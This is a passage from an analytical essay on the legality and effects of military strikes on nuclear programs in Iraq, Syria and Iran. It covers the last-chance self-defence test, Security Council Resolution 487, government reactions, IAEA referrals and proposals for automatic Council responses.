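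The argument is strong in one kind of case. Suppose a government has decided to attack, is a week from finishing its bomb, and will load it onto a submarine as soon as it is ready. A rule that made the victim wait until the submarine surfaced would be hard to defend. Schmitt's original version of the last-chance test covers little beyond this case. He wrote more than twenty years ago that the enemy must have "irrevocably committed itself to attack". In 2022 he used the test to reject Russia's excuse for invading Ukraine, and wrote that it requires the ability to attack, a decision to attack, and a need for the defender to act now or lose the chance.

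Iran didn't have a nuclear weapon in June 2025, so it lacked the first of these, ability. According to Opinio Juris, Schmitt thought it reasonable, in writing about Israel's attack, to count a country as having the ability if it was likely to get it in the near term. Opinio Juris questions whether the near term is a week or a year, and how likely the weapon must be. It also asks whether a country with weak bombs may strike earlier than one with bunker busters, if the test depends on when a target moves out of reach. A government can answer all of these questions in its own favor, and the evidence is usually secret.

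Governments also get their evidence wrong. In 1981 defenders of the Osirak raid circulated a threat against Israel that they attributed to the Iraqi newspaper *Al-Jumhuriyah*. Thatcher's letter says that the quotation did not exist, as people in Israel had by then acknowledged. The newspaper had run an editorial about an earlier attack on the reactor, but the editorial attributed the view that the reactor endangered Israel to Begin and his circle. The last-chance test depends mostly on the enemy's intentions, so a mistake like this could start a war. It would matter little under Webster's test, which depends on whether an attack is visibly on its way.

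Even a good test becomes law only when states accept it. Opinio Juris counts four governments that have endorsed the last-chance reading: the United States, Britain, Australia and, probably, Israel. It contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, whose ministers said in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". Governments can join a bloc's communiqué with little consequence, so it may overstate how strongly each member feels. But changing a rule that binds all states requires the support of far more than four.

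The last-chance test might have justified a strike on Iran if Iran had chosen to build a nuclear weapon and use it. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the test requires both the ability to attack and an irrevocable decision to do so. The public evidence in 2025 showed neither an ability to launch a nuclear attack nor an irrevocable decision to launch one. Shany and Cohen report that even Schmitt, with two colleagues, saw no comparable justification before the 2026 war began.

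### What the Council said about Osirak

The Security Council has ruled only once on the bombing of a nuclear reactor by a state claiming self-defense. When it met on 19 June 1981 to vote on the Osirak raid, it first heard IAEA head Sigvard Eklund address Israel's main claims about the reactor, as recorded in the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981). Eklund said Iraq could have made about 8 kg of plutonium a year, roughly one bomb's worth, only by surrounding the core with a blanket of natural or depleted uranium, which an inspector would have noticed just by looking. Israel had also reported destroying a hidden laboratory 40 meters under the reactor, a depth it later corrected to four meters. Eklund said inspectors knew the space well. It held the control rod machinery, and its thick concrete and steel ceiling made it useless for producing plutonium.

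If Eklund was right, Iraq could not easily have made a bomb at Osirak while inspectors were visiting, and Israel had other ways to protect itself. Thatcher also doubted that Iraq could have developed the capability without detection. Eklund's account doesn't cover what Iraq might have done after expelling the inspectors.

All fifteen members then voted for Resolution 487. The Council "strongly condemns" the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter (paragraph 1) and calls on Israel not to carry out or threaten such attacks again (paragraph 2), which directly answers the Begin doctrine. It also describes the raid as a serious threat to the whole safeguards system on which the NPT depends (paragraph 3) and recognizes the right of Iraq and all other states, especially developing ones, to peaceful nuclear programs (paragraph 4).

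The fifth paragraph calls on Israel "urgently" to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The preamble notes that Israel never joined the NPT. The sixth paragraph entitles Iraq to "appropriate redress", but the Council named no sum and created no body to award one. The last paragraph asks the Secretary-General to keep the Council informed.

The resolution contains no sanctions and does not invoke Chapter VII. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained at the same meeting that her government had condemned the raid and thought Israel had not exhausted diplomacy, but would approve nothing that was "unfairly punitive" or harmed Israel's basic interests. She also quoted President Ronald Reagan's remark that Israel might sincerely have believed the raid was defensive. The United States could have vetoed the resolution but accepted one without penalties. The Council had therefore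 stated the rule plainly but left Israel free to ignore it, and Israel's reactor at Dimona is still outside safeguards.

### How governments reacted, from 1981 to 2026

Governments have not condemned any later strike of this kind as uniformly. The table below shows the main public reactions. Those for June 2025 come mostly from Galbraith and Verfassungsblog, and those for 2026 from Just Security and PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026).

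| Strike | Condemned it or disputed its legality | Avoided a legal judgment | Supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | All 15 Council members; the European Community | Few | None on the Council |
| Syria, 2007 | Syria, North Korea | Almost everyone else | Few openly |
| Iran, June 2025 | Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia, Sierra Leone; Saudi Arabia (Israel's strikes only) | Britain, France | Germany, NATO's secretary-general |
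| Iran, February–March 2026 | China, Russia, Pakistan, Spain, later Italy; the African Union | Britain, Denmark, Germany, Greece, Japan, Latvia, the Netherlands, New Zealand; the EU | Canada, Australia, Ukraine, Albania, NATO's secretary-general |

Even in 1981, some people doubted that the condemnations were sincere. One delegate, whose country had diplomatic relations with both Iraq and Israel, complained to the UN Security Council about suggestions that members privately applauded the raid they were deploring in public, and insisted that the raid was "wrong in itself". Britain, at least, stood by its condemnation. Thatcher told Parliament two days after the raid that it was a "grave breach of international law" (Hansard, 1981), and a minister said in 1994 that the government's opinion had not changed (Hansard, 1994).

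Other governments' silence about the 2007 raid is weak evidence of what the law permits. Syria complained about Israeli aircraft in its airspace but denied having a reactor, so it could hardly ask the Council to condemn the destruction of one. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. Other governments therefore had no legal claim to accept or reject. The head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, did object in 2008 that Israel had undermined verification by using force on its own.

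In June 2025 several Western governments worded their responses to the strikes on Iran carefully. Britain told the Security Council that the United States had acted to "alleviate" the threat from Iran's program and that British forces had not taken part, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). France learned of the strikes "with concern", according to OPB's *World reacts to U.S. strikes on Iran with alarm, caution* (2025). Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, saw "no reason to criticize" either the United States or Israel.

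In 2026 the European members of the Council did not outright condemn the United States or Israel for their strikes on Iran, though Britain condemned Iran's retaliation. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, rejected "the unilateral military action by the United States and Israel", according to WBHM's *Here’s how world leaders are reacting to the US-Israel strikes on Iran* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned both the strikes and the retaliation.

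On 11 March the Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbors by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Bahrain drafted the resolution, which had 135 other co-sponsors and did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. Al-Monitor's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador called it a "blatant misuse" of the Council. A Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire failed the same day. Nine of the fifteen members abstained, leaving too few votes to pass it, according to The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026).

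### A new rule, or an exemption for the powerful

These reactions might mean that the law is changing. International custom changes when states act in a new way and other states go along, believing that the law allows it. The ban on force is harder to change than most rules because lawyers class it as a peremptory norm, like the bans on slavery and genocide. O'Connell argues that practice can widen such a norm but never narrow it.

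Very few governments have said that the law allows these strikes. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, said in 2025 that the American attack "did not break international law". In 2026 the more common defense was that the law mattered less than the result. The Dutch foreign minister said international law "isn't the only framework", and his Belgian counterpart admitted that the operation did not comply with the law but called it justified for global security. ECFR's *War over law* reports that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said the strikes fell outside international law while holding Iran primarily responsible for the war. People who defend the strikes this way are asking to excuse a violation, which presupposes that the rule still applies.

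The United States and Israel themselves claimed self-defense. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state tends to confirm a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within that rule. Neither country has proposed a doctrine that it would let Iran or Russia use. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to Shany and Cohen, takes this as proof that the two governments wanted an exemption for themselves.

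There is a fair amount of evidence that states have held back criticism because the attacker was powerful. In the week of the February 2026 attack, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia's breach of Article 2(4). Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told PassBlue that Europe's need to keep Washington engaged in its defense "vastly reduces" its freedom to criticize. Saudi Arabia condemned Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 but expressed only "deep concern" nine days later when the United States, a more powerful attacker, struck the same country, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The comparison isn't perfect, since Israel had also been killing Iranian commanders and scientists, but it is closer than any comparison across decades.

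Some of the critics were selective too. Shany and Cohen note that some states that condemned the 2026 attack had failed to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Power doesn't fully explain the softer reaction in 2026. Iraq was meeting its safeguards obligations in 1981, while Iran was not meeting its own in 2025 and by March 2026 had also killed thousands of protesters and fired on neighbors that had stayed out of the war. Shany and Cohen think many governments had stopped regarding Iran as a legitimate member of the international community. They compare the reaction with the one to NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, which many governments considered "illegal but legitimate". The reply in Just Security is that NATO claimed to be stopping atrocities, whereas neither attacker in 2026 had described its mission that way or chosen its targets to fit that aim. Both the attacker and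 the target's conduct were different in 1981 and 2026, so the softer reaction alone can't show which mattered more.

Governments' actions are better evidence than their statements. D'Alessandra reports that many US allies refused to let American forces launch attacks from bases on their territory in 2026. Britain at first withheld the base on Diego Garcia. Twenty-two countries later offered help, but only with escorting tankers after the fighting or defending Gulf states. Refusing a base annoys Washington far more than a carefully worded statement does. These governments were also worried about their own legal liability if they joined an unlawful attack.

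*Active, Articulated Silence* (Sedehi, 2026) argues that the European Union may have tacitly recognized the 2026 American and Israeli attack on Iran as lawful. Under customary law, when a state seriously violates a peremptory norm, other states and international organizations may not accept the result as legal. The EU issued more than ten statements on the war, several of which condemned Iran's responses, but never mentioned the attack. Treating this as recognition seems a stretch, because the International Court of Justice treats silence as meaningful only when another state's conduct "calls for a response", and an alliance gives governments plenty of other reasons to keep quiet. Sedehi does not claim that the EU's silence changes the law on force.

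On this evidence the rule has survived, but fewer governments are willing to apply it to the United States and its allies. The rule's survival may not reassure a threatened country. In 1981 the United States backed the ban and was willing to condemn its ally Israel. The United States has since become one of the attackers, and it can veto any resolution like 487.

### Rules that protect nuclear sites

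Separate rules protect certain places from attack, whatever the reason for the war. Among nuclear facilities, Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, covers only "nuclear electrical generating stations". A state that has joined the protocol may not attack one, even if it is a military target, when the attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The same applies to military targets close by. The protection lapses if the station gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

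Article 56 of Additional Protocol I would cover Bushehr, and it could cover a strike 350 meters from the reactor, like the one in March 2026. It wouldn't cover Osirak, which was a research reactor, or the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The ordinary rules on sparing civilians apply to those sites. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, so Article 56 does not bind them as a treaty obligation.

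The IAEA's General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, has gone further. In 1985 it declared that an armed attack on a nuclear facility devoted to peaceful purposes violates the principles of the UN Charter. In 1990 it said that an attack on a safeguarded facility, whether operating or under construction, would require the Security Council to act immediately. Scholars who signed a petition on Völkerrechtsblog about attacks on Iran cite the agency's resolutions alongside treaties and court rulings. But the General Conference can't bind states on the use of force, and an attacker can argue that the 1985 declaration doesn't apply by claiming that the facility was meant for building a bomb and so wasn't "devoted to peaceful purposes."

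On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. It covers reactors, enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and stores of radioactive material, whether or not they are peaceful. The agreement came into force in 1991, and since 1992 the two governments have exchanged lists of their sites every January, including after they fought in Kargil in 1999. Each side has facilities that the other could hit, so each gains from keeping the promise. Israel had no such incentive with Iraq or Syria, because neither could easily have struck Dimona.

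Iran tried to strengthen the general rule after the attacks of June 2025. That September, Iran, Russia, China and a few other states submitted a draft resolution to the IAEA General Conference to prohibit attacks on safeguarded nuclear sites. Diplomats told reporters that the United States lobbied hard against it and raised the possibility of cutting US funding for the agency. Iran withdrew the draft before a vote and asked for it to be taken up again in 2026.

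## Whether the Security Council had failed before the bombs fell

Defenders of these strikes often say that states bomb nuclear programs because the Security Council fails to deal with them. If so, somebody should have brought the program to the Council before the strike, and the Council should have had a chance to act and not taken it. A government might also strike without first asking the Council to act, because it expects the Council to fail, but that is a weaker excuse because it rests on the attacker's own forecast.

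The table shows how far the official process had gone by the day of each attack.

| Attack | Noncompliance finding by the IAEA Board | Referral to the Council | Council action on the program before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 7 June 1981 | None | None | None |
| Syria, 6 September 2007 | None until June 2011 | None until June 2011 | None |
| Iran, 13 June 2025 | 2005, and again the day before the attack | 2006, with no new one until September 2026 | Sanctions from 2006, suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal |
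| Iran, 28 February 2026 | As above | As above | Old sanctions back in force from September 2025 |

None of the four attacks came after the Security Council had refused a request from the Board or any government for measures against the program.

### Iraq: an inspected reactor and no complaint

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former IAEA deputy director general, points out in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018) that Iraq had been under a full safeguards agreement since 1972. In June 1981 the agency was reporting no violation at Osirak, so its Board had nothing to refer to the Security Council. However, Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any member take a dangerous situation straight to the Council, and there is no sign that Israel did so over Osirak.

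Israel had some reason to expect that a complaint to the Security Council would achieve nothing. Mutalov (2025), in *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*, writes that Cold War rivalry "severely restrained" the Council's response to the spread of nuclear weapons. In those years it took measures against only one country trying to build them, apartheid South Africa. France, which had sold Iraq the reactor, and the Soviet Union, Iraq's main arms supplier, could each have vetoed a resolution.

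Declining to punish a country with a clean inspection record is not a failure by the Security Council, so Israel first had to show that Iraq's clean record was worth little. Some people in 1981 thought so, including Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector. He told the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee that inspectors could look only at what Iraq had declared and had to ignore suspicious activity next to the reactor. He believed Iraq could secretly irradiate uranium at Osirak to make plutonium and remove it before an inspection. Anthony Fainberg, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, answered that the many foreign technicians on the site would have noticed. The head of the IAEA made a similar point to the Council about the inspectors.

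After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had for years run a secret weapons program alongside its declared nuclear program. Goldschmidt treats this as the event that exposed the weakness of the old safeguards, and it led to the Additional Protocol. The discovery supports half of Richter's warning, that inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss a whole program elsewhere. But Iraq had not hidden Osirak, and the discovery doesn't show that Iraq could have made plutonium there unnoticed, or what it was doing elsewhere in 1981.

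Israel could have responded to doubts about inspection by asking the Board or the Council for permanent monitoring at the reactor, or by asking France to withhold the fuel until Iraq agreed to it. It did lobby France, but nobody knows what the Council would have done if asked.

### Syria: a secret kept from the inspectors

In 1981 the IAEA knew about Iraq's Osirak reactor and had found nothing wrong there. Syria had not declared the building at Dair Alzour, and the governments that knew about it did not tell the agency, so in 2007 the IAEA was unaware of it.

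Israel showed its evidence to the United States in the spring of 2007, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush recalled in his 2010 memoir that American intelligence agencies were highly confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because nobody had found a plant for separating plutonium. Bush proposed exposing the reactor publicly and demanding that Syria dismantle it under inspection, while keeping force in reserve, but Olmert refused.

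Israeli leaders had practical reasons for secrecy before the raid. If Syria learned that the reactor had been discovered, it could move air defenses or civilians to the site, or talk to inspectors for months while its engineers finished the work. The reactor was also close to completion, and bombing it after startup would have risked the fallout that Begin had warned of in 1981. Israel and the United States kept quiet after the raid because they thought President Bashar al-Assad would be less likely to retaliate if nobody forced him to admit what he had lost. American officials gave this reason when they briefed the IAEA in April 2008, more than seven months after the bombing.

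These are reasons to fear a leak or a delay, and they would have applied even if the Council had been eager to act. Israel would have lost the advantage of surprise by telling the inspectors, and it valued that advantage more than anything it thought the inspectors could achieve.

Syria used the seven months to clear the wreckage. It let inspectors visit Dair Alzour once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, which should not have been in what Syria described as a non-nuclear military building. Syria then refused requests for further visits, documents and access to related sites.

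The IAEA had to work out what the building had been without returning to the site. *Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council*, by the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs (2011), describes how the agency did this under Yukiya Amano, who became its head in late 2009. The United States supplied detailed photographs of the site taken over several years, and agency experts compared the building's layout with that of a North Korean reactor designed to make plutonium. Amano was wary of relying on American intelligence, which had been wrong about Iraq in 2003, so the agency also sought independent evidence, including unclassified French satellite radar data. He gave Syria about a year to explain itself.

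In May 2011 Amano reported that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. Several governments thought this wording too weak to support a finding. According to Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, the agency's experts had told those governments they were virtually certain it was a reactor, and cautious lawyers had added the qualification. KUNC reported that Amano acknowledged the agency lacked "absolute proof".

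Amano never demanded a special inspection, although Washington urged him to. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards at the agency, told Crail that a Syrian refusal "would have lent much more substance to the referral". A refusal would have given the Board a clear breach to vote on, but without one it had to judge the remains of a demolished building.

On 9 June 2011 the Board voted 17 to 6 to find Syria noncompliant and refer it to the Council. Russia and China voted against, along with Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela. The resolution's thirteen sponsors had considered a softer text that would have found Syria noncompliant without immediately referring it, but Hibbs reports that they dropped the idea after learning that it would win over only one more country.

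In its resolution *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the IAEA Board also noted Amano's regret that nobody had given the agency the information in time and that force had been used before inspectors could establish the facts. The resolution's sponsors included the United States, which had held some of that information.

### How the strike weakened the referral

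The Secretary-General sent the resolution and the agency's reports to the Council in the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General* (2011). In July the agency's safeguards chief for the region, Neville Whiting, briefed the Council in private. Britain's ambassador called the briefing "devastating" and said it left no doubt that Syria had built a secret nuclear plant. Dawn reported that the Council took no action and that diplomats already thought sanctions unlikely.

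Russia and China objected that the Council no longer had any threat to the peace to act on. Russia told the Board before its vote that the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat to international peace and security". China's envoy, Wang Min, asked whether the Council should discuss everything that had happened in the past. Foreign Policy Blogs' *So Much For That* (2011) quoted Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Pankin, comparing the case to a murder investigation without a corpse, and replied that Syria had blocked the investigation of the site.

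Governments less friendly to Syria made the same objection. A diplomat from one of the abstaining countries told Crail that "if there ever was a threat, it was destroyed by the Israelis". Brazil, India and South Africa, which then had seats on the Security Council, all abstained. Hibbs adds that even some supporters of the resolution doubted that Syria's program still threatened world peace.

So the strike did weaken the referral, by removing the most obvious threat and much of the evidence and by giving hesitant governments a respectable reason to stay out. But it may not have changed the result, because Russia and China would probably have shielded Syria even if the reactor had still been standing, at least in 2011. NATO was bombing Libya that summer under a Council resolution that the two had let pass, and both suspected that the Western powers wanted to overthrow Assad too. In October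 2011 they vetoed a draft condemning his violent crackdown on protesters, even though the crackdown was still going on and no foreign air force had intervened to stop it.

Russia and China might not have blocked Security Council action on Syria in 2007. Over the previous year, they had joined unanimous votes to impose sanctions on North Korea once and on Iran twice. If the United States had taken its photographs of the Syrian reactor to the IAEA that summer, inspectors could still have asked to see the building, and the referral would have reached a Council that was regularly acting on such cases. Syria might have stalled anyway. By the time anyone asked the Council to act, conditions were far worse, partly because of the raid.

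### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Assad's government let the IAEA back into parts of the program in 2024, and inspectors took samples at three places linked to Dair Alzour, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December. The new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised unrestricted access in June 2025. The agreement covered four locations, including the reactor site, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*.

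The samples from 2024 contained processed uranium. According to Newsday, Grossi told the Board in September 2025 that some particles were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making reactor fuel. Inspectors returned to take more samples.

In August 2026, IAEA inspectors saw the reactor's excavated cooling system and confirmed that it was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". Grossi said the reactor had been set up for making weapons, ABC News reported in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. On 17 July, the Syrian government had written to the agency to disclose a previously undeclared site, where inspectors found natural uranium metal. North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, the apparent model for Syria's, uses the same material as fuel.

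These discoveries support Israel's claim about what it bombed and undermine the argument Russia and China made in 2011. If the uranium metal dates from before the raid, as seems likely, it stayed outside safeguards for nearly nineteen years while Council members said there was nothing to discuss. A bomb can wreck a reactor without touching fuel or records stored elsewhere, and inspectors reached these only when a cooperative government led them there.

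Even so, being right about the building does not settle whether Israel should have bypassed the inspectors. Its intelligence in 2007 was good enough that a complaint to the IAEA would have been persuasive.

### Iran: a finding without a referral

Iran is the only one of the three countries that the Board had found noncompliant before an attack. *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations* (Jones, 2025) reports that the resolution passed on 12 June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it. Israel attacked Iran the next day.

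The resolution did not refer Iran to the Security Council. In paragraph 3 of the IAEA text, the Board made its finding under Article XII.C of the Statute, which requires a report to the Council. In paragraph 5, it invoked a separate duty to notify the Council of questions "within the competence" of that body, and found that Iran's program raised such questions. In paragraph 6, it postponed both the report and the notification, deciding that it "will address the timing and content" later. A referral needed a separate resolution, as The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains, and the Board did not pass one until September 2026.

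The Board deliberately held the referral in reserve while the United States and Iran negotiated, and the United States had helped to draft the text. In paragraph 7 the Board listed what Iran still had to do, such as explain the uranium traces and say where the missing material and equipment had gone. In paragraph 11 it backed a diplomatic solution, "including the talks between the United States and Iran". The next round was due in Oman on 15 June.

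There were signs that the talks might not get that far. President Donald Trump had warned that Israel or the United States could bomb Iran's nuclear sites if the talks failed, and on 11 June Washington said it was moving some staff out of the region. Iran answered the Board's vote with plans for more enrichment. Israel called on the world to respond "decisively" and attacked Iran a few hours later.

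The timing made many people suspect that the vote was meant to prepare for the attack. The United States denied this at an emergency meeting of the Board on 16 June, where the American official McCoy Pitt said the resolution was not "connected to Israel's actions in any way", as reported in JNS's *US says IAEA censure of Iran not tied to Israeli offensive*. In the same speech he called the finding "long overdue" and affirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

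Pitt was probably right that the vote did not cause the attack. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said on 13 June that he had ordered preparations the previous November, and an operation of that size takes months to plan. But the vote was useful to Israel's defenders, who could say that the world's inspectors had lost patience. It is harder to claim that the process had failed, because the Board had given Iran a list of urgent demands less than a day before the attack.

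The Council had Iran's program before it at the time, though not through a referral. On 9 June, France, Germany and Britain had written to it about Iran and the 2015 nuclear deal, and Iran rejected their allegations in its *Letter dated 11 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025). The three governments' power to restore sanctions mattered more than the letters. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, any remaining party could declare that Iran had seriously broken the deal. The old Council sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Under this procedure, known as snapback, Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to protect Iran.

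When Israel attacked, three governments friendly to it had a way to restore UN sanctions that nobody could veto, and they had said they might use it. They used it that summer, and the sanctions returned in September 2025. One can reasonably doubt that sanctions would have changed Iran's mind, but no veto prevented these governments from trying.

The formal case against Iran had advanced very little by the time of the February 2026 attack. The finding was eight months old, and the Board still hadn't reported it to the Council. The United States and its European partners had chosen to wait, and nobody had asked the Council to go beyond the restored sanctions. The referral came more than six months into the war, when, as in Syria, the bombing had become part of the argument against referral. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the attackers had disrupted inspections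 and then used "that very disruption as a pretext" for the resolution, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. His complaint is only partly fair, because the original finding concerned uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain long before the first strikes.

### Actual and expected inaction

On this record, the attackers struck because they expected the Council to do nothing useful, not because it had done nothing when asked. In terms of the earlier calculation, they were guessing at *e*, the chance that collective enforcement would work, and each attack made it harder to find out whether the guess was right.

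The expectation had some basis, because the Council has been slow even in the clearest cases. The IAEA Board first reported North Korea to the Council in April 1993, after the country refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Council responded with a resolution that "called upon" North Korea to reconsider, wording that created no binding duty. Goldschmidt counts 13 years until the Council adopted its first binding measures in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a bomb. He mainly blames China, which opposed effective sanctions until 2017 because it feared North Korea might collapse.

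With Iran the delay was shorter but may have done as much damage. In September 2003 the Board called on Iran to suspend enrichment, but had no power to order it to. Goldschmidt notes that that November Iran still had no working centrifuge plant at Natanz and no working plant to make the gas for one, and had not begun building its heavy-water reactor. The Council didn't adopt a binding resolution until December 2006, by which time, in his view, the situation was "practically irreversible".

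Most of that delay, however, happened before the Council had the case. The Board did not report Iran to the Council until early 2006, more than two years after the agency had detailed Iran's violations. The Council then ordered Iran to stop enriching and imposed sanctions within the year. In 2025 and 2026 the Board again waited, this time for nearly fifteen months. In both periods the governments on the Board, including the Western ones, held the case back to leave room for negotiations, although the Council gets the blame for being paralyzed.

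The strikers also have a better argument than Council inaction, which is that the Council did act on Iran and its measures didn't work well enough. Goldschmidt describes the sanctions of those years as very limited and aimed mainly at particular people and organizations, and Iran kept enriching in defiance of them. Someone who concluded in 2025 that UN sanctions could not stop Iran had evidence for that view. But the lesson could as easily be that the sanctions were late and weak, or that the 2015 deal they had helped bring about should have been kept. The United States left that deal in 2018, before Iran began abandoning its own commitments.

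The expectation that the Council would fail was best founded in Syria's case, because the Council had taken at least ten months to sanction Iran after a referral, and Israel thought the reactor would start much sooner than that. It was least convincing in June 2025, when the Board had only just made its finding and snapback was still unused. In February 2026, a forecast that Russia and China would veto anything new was surely correct. That September they vetoed a related measure, a US proposal to renew the panel of experts that monitored the restored sanctions. Eleven members voted in favor, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

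That veto can't have caused the war, which had already started. It also doesn't show how the two governments would have voted if nobody had bombed Iran. In 2011 Hibbs thought evidence of Iranian weapons work might persuade them to support action, and by then they had voted for four rounds of sanctions. Their relations with the West are far worse now for reasons that have little to do with Iran, above all Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

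### Making the Council's response predictable

If governments strike because they expect the Council to stall, one remedy is for the Council to decide its response in advance. Goldschmidt has argued for this since leaving the IAEA. In *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Goldschmidt, 2006), he proposed a standing resolution that would automatically authorize three steps whenever the agency found a state noncompliant. Goldschmidt (2008) added a model agreement giving inspectors wider powers for as long as the case lasted.

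In the 2018 version, the Council would adopt the standing resolution before any particular case arose, under Article 41 of the Charter, which covers sanctions but not force. It would then work as follows:

1. The Board finds a state noncompliant, and the agency asks the Council to apply the standing resolution.
2. The Council automatically orders the state to give inspectors temporary extra access, including to people, purchasing records and military workshops. The state must also suspend all work on producing or processing nuclear fuel.
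3. The state must sign a separate safeguards agreement for each nuclear facility. Unlike the usual kind, these agreements stay in force if the state leaves the NPT.
4. If the agency can't confirm within 60 days that the state is complying, the Council meets at once to vote on sanctions. The resolution doesn't fix how severe they should be, and the permanent members keep their veto.

The extra access would end once the agency concluded that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Goldschmidt would also be more lenient with a state that comes forward and cooperates. He cites Libya, which gave up its secret program in 2003. The Board reported Libya to the Council in 2004 for information only.

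Goldschmidt's plan would not have taken effect in Iraq, where the Board had no violation to find, or in Syria in 2007, where the Board didn't know about the reactor. It would have applied in Iran from 12 June 2025. Iran would have faced a binding order to stop enriching and open its military workshops, and the 60 days would have run out in the middle of August. Israel would have had a date to wait for, and the United States would have had a reason to ask it to wait, though the plan would not have required either country to do so.

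The proposal would also give every finding heavier consequences, which could make the Board reluctant to reach one. The Board has held back even without an automatic penalty. Mutalov writes that in February 1993 it censured North Korea but deliberately avoided the word "non-compliance", because using it would have triggered a duty to report. Goldschmidt complains that the Board made a similar omission with Iran in 2003. If a finding also shut down a country's nuclear industry, governments that hoped for a deal would have even more reason to delay the finding.

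Many governments don't trust the Board with that much power either. It condemned Syria with the support of fewer than half its members. Hibbs calls the Board a political body and writes that many non-aligned countries had lost confidence in the agency's experts. He suggests that an expert panel could define noncompliance, so that votes would depend less on alliances. But he warns that a strict definition could show cheats exactly how far they can go and leave the Board unable to deal with a violation nobody had foreseen.

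Under this plan, a permanent member could still veto the standing resolution or, later, the sanctions. Goldschmidt accepts this but argues that forcing an early vote would make sanctions more likely. For a state that leaves the NPT, he also asks the five permanent members to declare that none of them intends to veto sanctions alone. This declaration would not be legally binding, and it would not have changed the votes on Syria or Iran, where Russia and China acted together.

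Snapback removed the veto, but its history since 2025 is not encouraging. The procedure worked as written, and the UN Secretary-General acknowledged that the sanctions were back. Russia and China denied it. They hold that the subject lapsed with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, and in September 2026 they used the ordinary veto to end the expert panel's work. The General Assembly then met to discuss the veto, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports, but the Assembly can't overturn one. An automatic rule can formally impose sanctions over the objections of two great powers, but it can't make them stop trading with the country concerned.

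Russia and China also have a reason to refuse any such rule. In July 2006 they insisted on keeping Chapter VII out of a resolution on North Korea's missiles because, according to Mutalov, they feared that the United States would treat it as a license for its own economic or military action. Goldschmidt chose Article 41 to rule out force. But on the first day of the 2026 war, the American ambassador defended the attack by citing Iran's defiance of earlier UN resolutions, and Russia and China can now point to that as a recent example.

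## Whether bombing delays a nuclear weapon or hastens it

Bombing a nuclear program can change both how much work remains before the country has a weapon and how hard its government pushes to finish. Suppose a country is twenty years from a weapon at its present pace. A raid destroys enough to add ten years of work, but the government responds by tripling its pace. The weapon is now ten years away instead of twenty. A raid delays the weapon only if it increases the remaining work by a larger proportion than it increases the pace. If the government wasn't working on a weapon, a raid that persuades it to start brings the weapon nearer, no matter how much the raid destroys.

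### Iraq before and after the raid

In *Revisiting Osirak*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues that this is roughly what happened in Iraq. She drew on several new Iraqi sources, including interviews after the 2003 invasion with scientists from the program, among them Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who came to run it.

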